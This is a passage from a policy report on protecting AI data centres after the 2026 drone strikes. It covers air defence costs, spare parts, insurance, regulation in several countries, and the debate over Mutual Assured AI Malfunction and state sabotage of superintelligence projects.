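| Interceptor drone of the kind Ukraine uses | $3,000 | $600,000 |

These figures leave out the radars, launchers and crews. A new Patriot battery with its missiles costs around $1 billion. Cheap interceptors also have a shorter range and cannot stop ballistic missiles, so a country that faces those as well needs several kinds of interceptor.

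A $4 million Patriot missile can be worth firing at a $35,000 drone if the drone would otherwise shut down a site worth billions. Supply is a bigger problem than cost. The manufacturer delivered about 600 of these missiles in 2025, so a defender who fired 200 in one night would use a third of a year's production, which cities, air bases and power stations also need.

Even good defences let some drones through. If a site has a 99% chance of stopping each drone, it has only a 37% chance of stopping every drone in an attack of 100. The UAE had advanced American air defences when Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres there. Air defence therefore works best with buildings that can survive a few hits.

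Jammers can block a drone's radio link to its operator or the satellite signals it uses to navigate. They cost little to use repeatedly and can affect many drones at once. They work less well against drones that can navigate without those signals, and do nothing against debris or an aircraft already falling towards the site. Jamming can also interfere with nearby phones and aircraft. Russia has often shut down mobile internet to hinder Ukrainian drones, cutting people off from the online services that data centres provide. In many countries, private owners cannot legally use jammers or interceptors.

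### Spare transformers, chips and repair ships

Spare parts can greatly shorten the stoppage after an attack. A site with 100,000 AI chips wastes about $3.1 million each day it is idle. If a $10 million spare transformer would cut a six-month stoppage to one month, it would save around $470 million, so it is worth buying if the chance of needing it is more than about 2%.

Utilities can share the cost of spares. American utilities have had a programme for sharing transformers since 2006. In 2012 a government-backed project moved three specially designed transformers from St Louis to Houston and had them running within a week. Ordinary spares may not fit every site, but a company that used the same design at several sites could share one spare between them. A design fault would then affect all of those sites. The company should store the spare well away from the transformers it might replace.

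The Institute for Progress wants the US government to give transformers and other power equipment for AI data centres priority under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president move essential orders to the front of the queue. The same power could cover the special steel that transformer makers need. Priority would get equipment to data centres sooner but would not itself increase the supply of transformers, so a utility repairing a town's substation might wait longer. The institute also proposes using the act to finance more production, which would do more for everyone but take longer.

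Spare chips make less sense because they are expensive and soon become outdated. Keeping 5,000 unused would cost about $56 million a year, based on the institute's figures. A company would usually do better to install them at another site and use them for work it can interrupt. Waiting until after an attack to buy them is risky. After the Yandex strikes, Russian companies expected servers and cloud services to become more expensive because of the shortage and the cost of protecting sites, according to The Insider.

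Ships and crews to repair undersea cables are scarce. Cable owners commonly pay to share a repair ship on standby and keep spare lengths of cable in depots. The United States also pays $5 million a year for each of two cable ships to be available in an emergency. These arrangements suit occasional accidents, but simultaneous attacks could overwhelm them. If two ships had to repair ten breaks and each repair took two weeks, the last cable would be out of service for ten weeks.

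### More sites, more fences

Dispersal makes each site less valuable as a target but gives the owner more to guard. A square campus of ten square miles has a perimeter of about 12.6 miles, while five square campuses of two square miles each have a combined perimeter of about 28 miles. Splitting one campus into *n* equal parts of the same shape multiplies the total length of fence by √*n*. Each site also needs its own guards, alarms, power connection and perhaps air defence. An owner may decide to protect the smaller sites more lightly, since losing one would matter less.

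Owners also have to choose between safety and a good power supply. Electricity is only a small part of the cost of an AI data centre, although training uses so much power that *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling* recommends taking advantage of regional differences in electricity prices. By the Institute for Progress's figures, paying 50% more for electricity would raise the annual cost of the chips, building and power by about 2.4%. Many owners could afford that for a safer location, but they would find it much harder to accept waiting several more years for a power connection.

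Choosing a site in the UAE involves difficult trade-offs. A site near Al Dhafra might benefit from the base's air defences, but the base hosts American troops and Iran has targeted it. The country's northern mountains offer natural protection, but they are closer to Iran, so defenders would have less warning. The Council on Foreign Relations also points to the rising cost of insurance in the Gulf, which can partly offset the benefit of cheap energy.

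### Special Compute Zones

In early 2025 the Institute for Progress proposed a way to make American companies pay for stronger security without falling behind their competitors. The government would designate Special Compute Zones for AI clusters of at least five gigawatts, speed up permits and help finance the power plants. In return, the companies would have to protect their models, equipment, staff and suppliers against the most capable attackers.

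Intelligence agencies would also advise companies on theft and sabotage, screen people with sensitive access, track shipments and test the defences by attacking them. The institute points out that federal grants for chip factories and power grids already come with security conditions. Under the chip programme, the government can demand its money back if a company breaks the conditions. These precedents make the zones look workable, since companies want power quickly and the government can help them get it.

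The most obvious objection to the zones is that they would put a lot of computing in one place. The UAE is reportedly breaking up a campus of exactly the minimum size the institute proposes. Concentration makes it easier to guard secrets, and the institute was mainly concerned with theft when it wrote the proposal, a year before the strikes on Amazon. A site in Nevada also faces much less danger from drones than one in Abu Dhabi. But an enemy would gain more by disabling a five-gigawatt zone than by disabling a smaller site.

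To speed up permits, the institute suggests keeping some environmental assessments secret and using national security powers to limit lawsuits. This would leave local residents with fewer lawful ways to oppose a data centre, and could increase the anger that has already led to threats against officials.

The government may also have weakened its bargaining position. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres without making strong security a general condition. A company that can already get a fast permit has less reason to accept expensive rules in exchange for one. The government could still offer finance and priority for scarce equipment, and in return ask for separate power feeds, shared spares and enough capacity elsewhere to survive the loss of a site. None of these is on the institute's list of security standards.

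## Who must protect these sites and who pays

In the United States, owners mostly decide how secure a data centre should be. Britain, the European Union and Singapore are moving towards legal requirements. Owners in the United States and most of Europe may watch for drones but normally may not jam them or shoot them down. Owners and their customers bear much of the loss from an attack, because cloud contracts and ordinary insurance policies usually exclude war.

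### Why owners may spend too little

An outage harms people who have no contract with the data centre's owner. If a bank's servers fail, its customers cannot pay for their shopping, and neither they nor the shops can charge the cloud company for their losses. Economists call such a cost an externality, and an owner that ignores it buys less protection than society needs.

In October 2025 a fault in one Amazon region disrupted payment apps, an airline and several banks. Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told a House subcommittee that the outage may have cost the world economy billions of dollars in less than a day. Many other businesses are exposed to such outages. The UK government says 28% of British businesses, and 62% of large ones, rely on data centre services.

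The opposing view is that contracts, reputation and customers' own backups already give owners enough reason to protect their sites.

Contracts do little to make cloud companies bear their customers' losses. Cloud companies give customers credits when service falls below a promised level, but the credits depend on the customer's bill rather than its losses. Suppose a retailer pays $10,000 a month for cloud services and loses $500,000 in sales during an outage. Even a full refund for the month would cover only 2% of the loss. The retailer could pay for a second region for more protection, but it would also consider only its own losses when deciding.

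Reputation has some effect. Yandex waived its cloud fees until the end of October, even while claiming that the attacks excused it from its obligations (The Moscow Times, *Yandex Waives Cloud and Software Fees After Ukrainian Drone Attacks*, 2026). Amazon reportedly gave its Gulf customers about $150 million in credits (Moneywise, *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers*). But customers do not easily leave a big cloud company. Amazon's cloud revenue grew by 24% in the quarter of the October 2025 outage, its fastest rate in more than three years. Montgomery puts the combined market share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 63%, so unhappy customers have few alternatives of similar size.

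Backups saved many customers' data in the Gulf and Russia but did less to keep services running. Meduza reported that the supermarket chain Magnit and the fast-food chain Vkusno i Tochka were among the companies that lost service when Ukraine struck Yandex. Both could presumably have afforded a second provider, but they may have judged that a rare outage would cost them less. That decision would be sensible for the companies but not necessarily for their customers.

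Christian (2026) argues in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that the usual cloud redundancy failed in the Gulf because several sites were damaged at once. No single customer has a reason to pay for the spare capacity that all customers would need after such an attack.

The market therefore handles ordinary faults and protects each customer's data reasonably well, but it deals badly with the loss of several sites together. This weakness supports rules on spare capacity and shared dependencies more than rules on fences. It doesn't mean owners should pay for everything, because customers can make a second copy of their data more cheaply than anyone else can protect the first, owners are best placed to install fire walls and separate cooling units, and only governments can provide air defence against missiles.

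### The law in Britain, the EU and Singapore

In some countries, sites that the government labels "critical" mainly receive advice and help, while in others they face inspections and fines.

| Place | Position in late 2026 | Main duties on owners |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Critical national infrastructure since September 2024, with a bill on duties in its final stages | None from the designation itself |
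| European Union | Covered by the NIS2 directive on network security | Manage risks, including physical ones, and report serious incidents |
| Singapore | Law passed in October 2026 | Major sites need a licence and must meet security and resilience rules |
| United States | Partly covered by two existing critical infrastructure sectors | No general federal security standard for private data centres |

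#### United Kingdom

The 2024 designation gave British data centres a dedicated government team and better access to the security agencies. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would impose duties on data centres by regulating them as essential services. As introduced, it covered sites with a computing capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if a company used the site only for its own work.

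Owners would have to tell their regulator about a significant incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72, according to Mondaq's *UK to update cyber security regime with Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. They would also have to alert customers who might be affected. Alerting customers partly addresses the economic problem, since those who hear about a failure early can move their work or warn their own users.

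The bill went to the House of Lords in June 2026, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026). Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. Even after the bill becomes law, owners' duties will start only when ministers make further regulations, according to Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres*. The designation had not yet led to any binding security duty after more than two years.

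#### European Union

NIS2 applies to most medium-sized and large data centre companies. They must manage every kind of risk to their systems, including fire, theft, power failure and hacking, and give a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. The largest companies face fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Many governments missed the October 2024 deadline for writing NIS2 into national law, so enforcement began unevenly. Mondaq's *Major changes to UK cyber legislation* calls the British plan a much more limited overhaul than NIS2.

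A second EU law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, covers sabotage, terrorism and natural disasters. It required governments to identify their critical companies by July 2026, including some in digital infrastructure. However, it exempts digital infrastructure companies from most of its duties because NIS2 already covers them. The physical security of European data centres therefore depends mainly on a cybersecurity law, and on whether regulators who usually deal with hacking also ask about physical risks such as drone attacks and damage to substations.

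#### Singapore

Singapore's law is stricter in some ways. *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres will need a licence, and that the regulator can fine a company S$1 million or 10% of its turnover in Singapore. A licence is easier to enforce in a small country with little room for new data centres, because owners cannot easily threaten to build elsewhere.

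### What an American designation would do

The United States lists 16 critical infrastructure sectors. Each has a lead federal agency, which is supposed to identify risks to the sector, share information and help owners respond to incidents. Data centres fall partly under information technology and partly under communications, and CISA leads both.

Designating a sector as critical infrastructure does not by itself impose security standards on private owners. American Security Project says that lead agencies can set minimum requirements, but this probably overstates their powers. Americans for Responsible Innovation also supports designation, but separately asks Congress to let the government set security baselines for AI infrastructure, which would be unnecessary if designation were enough.

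In 2021 CISA proposed four tests for a new sector, which Americans for Responsible Innovation applies to AI:

1. Its assets provide common functions to the economy, government or society.
2. Disrupting it would do debilitating harm to security, the economy, or public health and safety.
3. Existing rules and institutions do not manage its risks adequately.
4. It would benefit from the coordination that a designation brings.

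The 2025 Amazon outage is good evidence that the largest cloud regions meet the second test. It would be harder to show that a site that only trains models meets it, because the public might not notice if the site stopped running. Supporters and opponents disagree most about the third and fourth tests.

Supporters of a new sector also disagree about what it should cover. American Security Project wants a 17th sector for AI data centres. Americans for Responsible Innovation would also include AI models and chip manufacturing. Montgomery suggested combining data centres with cloud companies, since the same firms often own both. A sector limited to AI data centres would be hard to define because the same building may run a chatbot and store a hospital's records.

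#### The April 2026 hearing

On 29 April 2026 a House Homeland Security subcommittee heard from four witnesses on these questions. Its chairman, Andy Ogles, complained that the current system does not make clear which agency should lead the response to an attack on a data centre. Three witnesses favoured treating data centres separately, according to CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers*. One of them, Robert Mayer of the trade association USTelecom, saw a benefit in giving data centres their own coordinating council. The fourth witness, Scott Algeier of the IT industry's information-sharing group, took no position on creating a new sector but said data centres were "integrated already" into discussions of critical infrastructure.

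The written testimony was more cautious. One of Montgomery's six recommendations was a new sector for space systems, but for data centres he asked only that Congress make CISA explain where they fit. Visner (2026), who chairs the space industry's information-sharing group, wrote almost entirely about satellites, although he told the hearing that protecting data centres as critical infrastructure was "absolutely necessary". MeriTalk's *Data centers, satellites could gain critical infrastructure label* reported that Congress was considering both designations. Neither Congress nor the president appears to have created a data centre sector since.

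### Arguments against a new sector

#### Overlapping rules

In his written testimony, Mayer listed several federal bodies that already claim authority over parts of the technology supply chain, including the Commerce Department, the FCC and the Pentagon. He wanted Congress to align their powers rather than add "new, overlapping requirements". The American Security Project shares his complaint but argues that a separate sector would bring the rules together. That would work only if Congress also removed some of the existing requirements, because otherwise owners would have one more agency to deal with.

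#### Slower building

New standards could delay data centres that the government wants built quickly. The designation alone would probably cause little delay, because it imposes no standards, but it would also achieve less. Supporters who promise strong protection with no burden on builders are combining the benefits of two different policies. In April Bloomberg Government found no sign that the Trump administration wanted new security requirements for data centres. Some owners were already going beyond ordinary practice by building their own substations.

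#### Subsidies for profitable companies

The American Security Project estimates that the United States needs an additional $2 billion of cyber and physical defences for AI data centres by 2030. It also reports that more than $500 billion has gone into new data centres. The defences would cost less than 0.4% of that, or about 6% of the estimated cost of Stargate Abilene. If the estimate is roughly right, the companies can afford the work and the government has little reason to pay for it. The figure also weakens the companies' argument that better security would cost too much.

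Public money is easier to justify for protection that many users share, such as spare transformers or intelligence about foreign saboteurs. Special Compute Zones are a compromise in which companies would pay for security in return for faster permits and help with financing.

#### Existing coverage and a weak agency

Algeier has a point that data centres are already part of the system, since his group includes data centre companies and has set up a special interest group for them. But coordination within the industry does not cover the services a data centre depends on. The American Security Project points out that no federal body is responsible for the connection between water systems and the data centres they cool. CISA had planned to study how a data centre failure might spread to sectors such as healthcare, but stopped during the 2026 government shutdown.

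The best practical argument against relying on a designation is that a new sector would give more work to CISA, which cannot do the work it already has. Montgomery reports that about 40% of posts in the agency's key mission areas were vacant, and that the White House had proposed cutting its funding by another $707 million. The latest public plan for the communications sector dates from 2015. The government had also suspended the council that gave companies legal protection when they discussed vulnerabilities with officials, and some companies then cancelled meetings and refused to share findings.

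Congress might achieve more with a narrower reform that requires owners of the largest sites to report physical intrusions, serious outages and shared dependencies. Reporting would cost them little and provide the evidence that both sides lack.

### Who may stop a drone

American owners can generally watch for drones with radar, cameras and microphones. Reading a drone's radio signals is legally riskier, because wiretapping laws may forbid intercepting them. Federal law also bans private jamming and treats drones as aircraft, so someone who shoots one down could face up to 20 years in prison. These rules make sense because jamming causes interference and a falling drone can injure people outside the fence.

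Until recently, only a few federal agencies could legally bring down a drone. In June 2025 President Trump ordered officials to write guidance for private infrastructure owners on detecting and tracking drones. He also told the Federal Aviation Administration to propose rules restricting flights over sensitive sites. A flight ban would help guards distinguish a threat from a lost hobbyist, although it would not stop an attacker.

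The larger change came in December 2025, when the SAFER SKIES Act, part of the annual defence law, extended counter-drone powers to state and local police. Officers must first complete federal training and use approved equipment. The law covers threats to critical infrastructure, so police could probably protect a data centre that falls under one of the existing sectors. It does not give these powers to the owner's guards.

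Police powers help only if trained officers are nearby. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 60 kilometres in 20 minutes, so a unit 20 minutes away would need a warning while the drone was still 60 kilometres from the site. An owner could pay for better detection, but the police would still have to decide whether a data centre deserved a permanent team more than an airport or a stadium did.

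In Europe, national law determines who may bring down a drone, and the power usually belongs to the police or armed forces. Britain bans unauthorised jamming. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in October 2025 to let federal police shoot drones down. After drones closed Copenhagen Airport in September 2025, Denmark's transport minister said the government would propose letting infrastructure owners themselves shoot drones down. The European Commission's February 2026 plan for drone security left these powers with national governments.

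None of these arrangements is meant for a military attack on the scale of those in the Gulf, where the host country is responsible for air defence. The American Security Project notes that no legal framework defines what the US government owes to privately owned American AI sites abroad. An American company that builds in the UAE therefore depends on Emirati defences and whatever help Washington chooses to give.

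### What contracts excuse

A force majeure clause excuses a company from its obligations when an event outside its control makes them impossible to meet. On 10 October 2026, after the first two Ukrainian strikes, Yandex added a list of such events to its user agreement. The list included drone attacks, other military action, terrorism and natural disasters, according to Kommersant. Yandex said the change only clarified terms already in force for many services. A source at the company told the Russian business outlet RBC that the clause was unnecessary because the Russian Civil Code already covered such events.

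If that source is wrong, the timing matters. A clause added on 10 October can hardly have been part of a customer's contract when drones hit Sasovo and Kaluga on the two previous days, although it was added before the strike near Vladimir. Yandex would then have to rely on the Civil Code or earlier terms for the first two strikes.

Article 401 of the Code generally makes a business liable for breaking a contract, even without fault, unless the cause was an event both extraordinary and unavoidable in the circumstances. Darbinyan (2026) argues in *Russian Companies Want To Avoid Liability for War-Related Damages* that companies may not be able to escape liability. A customer could argue that drone strikes were no longer extraordinary in Russia by late 2026. Yandex could answer that no private company could have prevented them. A court might also consider the strike separately from its results,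 since Yandex could not stop the drones but could perhaps have kept more spare capacity or turned on backups by default.

Kommersant reported that the force majeure period for Yandex's cloud customers lasted from 8 October to 18 November. Yandex resumed normal billing on 1 November but restored its full service guarantees only on 19 November, so customers paid standard rates for 18 days without them. But Yandex said it charged only for services that worked and that the main ones had been back since 23 October.

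A broad exemption from liability gives the owner less reason to prepare, but under full liability a cloud company would raise its prices for everyone or refuse to operate near a war. A compromise would excuse the service interruption but hold the company liable for failing to take precautions it had promised, such as keeping copies of data in separate places.

### What insurance covers

Ordinary property insurance covers fire, but usually not a fire started by a foreign military. Owners can buy war cover separately, as Simmons & Simmons' *Conflict and geopolitical instability* explains. Bracewell (2026), an American law firm, thinks policyholders in Gulf states that were not parties to the war have a credible argument that the standard exclusion wording does not apply to them. An owner might have to spend years in court to test that argument.

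The annual price of a $100 million war insurance policy in the Gulf rose from $250,000 before the war to $5 million by April 2026, or from 0.25% to 5% of the insured amount, according to the insurance broker Aon, cited in Hoffman (2026), *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*. Before the war, a data centre developer could buy up to $3 billion of cover for one site. At the April rate, that cover would have cost $150 million a year instead of $7.5 million, and insurers were no longer willing to provide as much.

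Higher premiums could encourage owners to protect their sites if insurers gave discounts for doing so. But $3 billion of cover is only a tenth of the cost of the first phase in Abu Dhabi. If hardening that phase cost $1.5 billion and halved the premium on $3 billion of cover, the owner would save $75 million a year, and the work would take 20 years to pay for itself through premiums alone. Most of the benefit would have to come from protecting the uninsured part.

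Large campuses are hard to insure even in peacetime. As much as half the value of a hyperscale campus may be uninsured, according to *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026). For a site as expensive as Stargate Abilene, that would be up to $16 billion.

When a cloud provider fails, its customers may be unable to claim for lost business, because that insurance usually pays only after physical damage and their own property may be unharmed. *The data center risk that rarely triggers a damage-based policy* (Wood, 2026) reports that three financial regulators have each handled this risk differently and that none has settled who pays. Customers can buy policies that cover a supplier's failure, but these may also exclude war.

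Governments sometimes take on part of the loss. Israel compensates owners for direct war damage to their property. The United States shares insurers' losses from attacks at home that the Treasury certifies as terrorism, but an attack must cause more than $5 million of insured losses to qualify. The Mesa explosion, which did less than $150,000 of damage, would have been too small to qualify even if prosecutors had called it terrorism. The programme also excludes property losses in a war that Congress has declared, and it is due to expire at the end of 2027.

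MEED's *Insurers will only cover a fraction of war damage* forecast that owners would pay most of the cost of repairing oil and gas facilities in the Gulf, with help from governments. States own many of those facilities and were likely to pay for repairs anyway. A foreign cloud company has no state owner to do so, and Moneywise reports that Amazon's insurance would not cover its losses in the Gulf.

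## Whether stronger protection makes rivalry between states safer

Advocates of protecting data centres assume that better protection makes everyone safer. Some strategists doubt this for the few sites where developers might one day build an AI powerful enough to dominate other countries. They argue that rivals who could not stop such a project by sabotage might resort to missiles. Other strategists reply that weak protection tempts a rival to strike first. Neither group has much direct evidence, since no publicly known attack on a data centre has aimed to halt a frontier AI project.

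### The argument for leaving sites vulnerable

The best-known version of the argument is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the AI data company Scale AI. They write about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that states will deter each other from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could still destroy the other after suffering a nuclear attack.

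The argument has four premises:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate all the others, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone.
2. Rivals would see this coming and would rather sabotage the project than accept the outcome.
3. They could do so, because frontier AI depends on huge, visible data centres and a fragile supply chain.
4. The leading state would know this and hold back.

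Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain why such a recursion could make a small lead decisive. They quote Sam Altman's suggestion that AI might do a decade of research in a year. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress.

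A state that felt threatened would start with spying and covert sabotage. If these failed, it could move to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to discuss these steps in advance, so that both sides understand a limited act of sabotage as a warning rather than the start of a war.

They also advise building large AI data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. States should avoid fortifying these sites in ways that suggest they are preparing to seek dominance, and should learn to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only serves consumers. American companies already build in remote places, but many of their campuses also serve users, so an attack on AI training there would harm those users too.

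Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates the prediction that states will behave like this from the claim that they should. He tests the prediction on a case in which the United States leads and China tries to stop it:

| Step | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
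| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25%. They are one researcher's judgements, and lowering or raising each by ten percentage points changes the result to 15% or 39%, respectively.

### Can rivals see a dangerous project in time?

Satellites can show how large a data centre is, but not what its chips are being used for. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), describes two errors that could follow. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips and suspect a superintelligence project when China was preparing a national cloud service. Or they might miss a new algorithm that needed little extra hardware. DeepSeek's January 2025 model reportedly surprised senior American officials.

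False alarms could easily outnumber true ones. Suppose a state watches 100 large AI projects, one of which is dangerous. Its analysts recognise a dangerous project 90% of the time and wrongly suspect a harmless one 5% of the time. On average, they would raise about five false alarms and 0.9 true ones, so an alarm would have about a 15% chance of being right.

David Abecassis, another critic, argues that time may also be short, because a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise red line, since uncertainty about where the line is may make a rival hold back. That is a fair point about the state being deterred, but the state making the threat still has to decide when to attack, and a vague line does not give it better information about its rival.

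### Would sabotage delay the project long enough?

The waits for transformers and chips suggest that losing a major campus could set a developer back by months or more. However, Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the developer could rebuild or move its training elsewhere. No single campus holds more than a few per cent of the world's AI compute, so a government that took over the project could gather replacement chips from other sites. In an emergency, it might accept the disruption to those sites' customers.

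Sabotage helps the attacker catch up only if it slows the rival more than the attacker. In April 2025 Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States, so delaying American work by six months would have let China draw level only if its own work continued undisturbed. The United States would have had strong reason to sabotage that work in return. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats slowing both countries as an advantage, because it would end the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match humans across most kinds of mental work.

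An attack can also make the victim more determined. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and historians still disagree about whether the strike delayed an Iraqi nuclear weapon or drove Iraq into a larger, secret programme.

### Is the threat believable, and would it start a war?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr made the most detailed early criticism of MAIM in a 2025 commentary for RAND. Mazarr restates its main points in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could then prevent the attack. Because nobody would know when the moment of danger had arrived, both sides would watch each other in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

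The RAND commentary also questions whether the threat of sabotage gives a state any reason to stop. A state that halts its project loses it for certain, while one that continues loses it only if the sabotage works. If sabotage has a 60% chance of success, continuing still leaves a 40% chance of finishing. To deter a determined state, the attacker would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project, which means a wider conflict.

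Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even if it does not stop a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research and might choose less alarming methods. This is reasonable, but it is a weaker claim than the original one, because the race would still continue, only more slowly.

An attacker also has to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear policy review of 2018, which they read as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same threat to support their own position, noting that no rival has taken down the American power grid by cyberattack, even though Washington has never said exactly what would trigger a nuclear response. If that threat deters attacks on the grid, it probably also deters sabotage of large AI campuses.

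In *Refining MAIM*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, compares the proposal with the usual conditions for deterrence. These include a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to punish anyone who crosses it. MIRI concludes that MAIM does not yet meet them. Hendrycks and Khoja think such comparisons use the wrong standard, because MAIM relies on preventing a project rather than retaliating afterwards. They add that the danger of war comes from building superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts their proposals.

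They have some support on that last point. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race between the United States and China as a game. In a single round, both would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. Delaney thinks attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if fighting over Taiwan had already begun.

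### If developers disperse or bury their sites

MAIM depends on AI projects staying easy to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that they will for now, because the largest data centres give off too much heat to bury easily and protecting them would take time and money that developers need to compete. But an owner who buried only the chips could restart after an attack by repairing the equipment on the surface.

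Distributed training is a bigger long-term problem for the theory, though today's frontier projects probably still need a few big sites. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that better algorithms and distributed training will eventually remove that need. It also argues that if projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missile attacks, and that this situation would be "dangerously unstable".

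That warning is the best argument against certain kinds of protection. A rival that can quietly corrupt a training run has an option well short of war. If better security removes that option, the rival must either accept the project or do something far more dangerous. Delaney therefore says that people who prefer MAIM to an American race might oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, RAND's SL5.

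If an AI company chooses a middle level of protection that keeps out criminals but not the best intelligence services, it cannot choose which of those services get in. A site open to Chinese spies is also open to Russian ones, and Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason to sabotage AI projects because it cannot otherwise compete.

### The argument for protection

Mazarr proposes almost the opposite of MAIM, a strategy he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". It combines promises not to attack with good intelligence, continued investment in AI and sites that can withstand an attack. He recommends hiding, dispersing, hardening and actively defending AI infrastructure so that nobody expects a first strike to succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, similarly proposes deterring conflict by making AI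 infrastructure more resilient.

Both draw on the Cold War. Mazarr argues that MAD kept the peace because neither side could destroy the other's nuclear forces in a first strike, whereas MAIM would make the threat of a first strike permanent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the nuclear case as a formula for the smallest prize that would make a first strike worthwhile:

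V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disables the enemy's weapons before they can fire back, D is the damage from a nuclear war, and I is a fixed cost. Suppose I is 1 and D is 100. If π is 90%, the attacker needs a prize of only about 12. If the enemy protects its weapons well enough to reduce π to 10%, the prize has to be 910.

The comparison with data centres is imperfect, because a protected missile submarine discourages an attack by being able to retaliate, whereas a protected data centre lets its owner finish the project the rival fears. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds no credible second strike in the race to AGI, and in its model a more severe disaster does not make a state less willing to deploy AGI first.

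Mazarr replies that superintelligence will probably arrive in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. No single project would then threaten a rival's survival, so the rival would have little reason to attack. He and Hendrycks disagree mainly on this point. Protecting the site might frighten a country's rivals into war if a few months of automated research could give that country lasting dominance, but protection mainly hinders attackers if AI progress stays gradual.

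Plans to strengthen protection may also prompt a rival to attack before the work is finished. Suppose the rival would gain 100 from stopping a project and lose 50 to retaliation, whether or not the attack succeeded. If an attack has an 80% chance of success today, the expected gain is 0.8 × 100 − 50 = 30. Once the owner has hardened the site, the chance falls to 20% and the rival would expect to lose 30, so it would only have reason to attack during construction. Protection that an owner builds in from the start, or adds quickly, leaves less time for such an attack than a fortification programme that takes years.

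Protection also guards against attackers who have no interest in the balance of power between the United States and China. Extremists, criminals and smaller states could exploit a site that its owner had left vulnerable to reassure a great power. Stolen model weights could give another country or a criminal group a powerful AI without the cost of building it. Deliberately leaving sites vulnerable is therefore hard to justify, even for someone who accepts the premises of MAIM.

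### What the strikes of 2026 show

Iran and Ukraine attacked data centres during wars already under way, and neither claimed to be stopping a frontier AI project. The strikes are therefore weak evidence about whether a nuclear-armed state would attack another's data centres in peacetime.

They do support one premise of MAIM, that a state can disable large, fixed sites with fairly cheap weapons. Clancy and Naugle (2026) conclude in *AI Sovereignty* that data centres become strategic targets as AI becomes an instrument of national power. They expect rivals to target electricity, water, chips and skilled workers as well as the buildings.

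The aftermath is less favorable for MAIM, because the attacks encouraged the kind of protection that would make later sabotage harder. Yandex has been dispersing its equipment, and the UAE is reportedly redesigning its campus.

These reactions also make protection harder to interpret. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state that hardens its AI projects while refusing transparency and negotiation would confirm its hostile intentions. Before March 2026, a blast-resistant AI campus might have looked suspicious. Now an owner in the Gulf can cite Iranian drones as a reason to build one, and a rival would need other evidence to tell ordinary caution from a bid for dominance.

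### Protection with inspections

A site can be hard to attack and still open to inspection. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that rival states jointly monitor a data centre's fence and gates, so that nobody can move AI chips in or out unseen. They think ordinary fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could watch them. The fence would then both keep saboteurs out and help reassure the rival state.

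Arms control offers a precedent. From 1988, American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in the Soviet Union, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Each side could check what left the other's plant without seeing everything that happened inside.

Counting chips does not reveal what they are doing, so Scher and Thiergart assess other methods too. They made these estimates of development time in November 2024, assuming strong political support:

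| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Register of who owns AI chips and where they are | High | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of fences and gates | High | Under 2 years |
| Network limits that allow a site to serve users but not train large models | High | 1–2 years |
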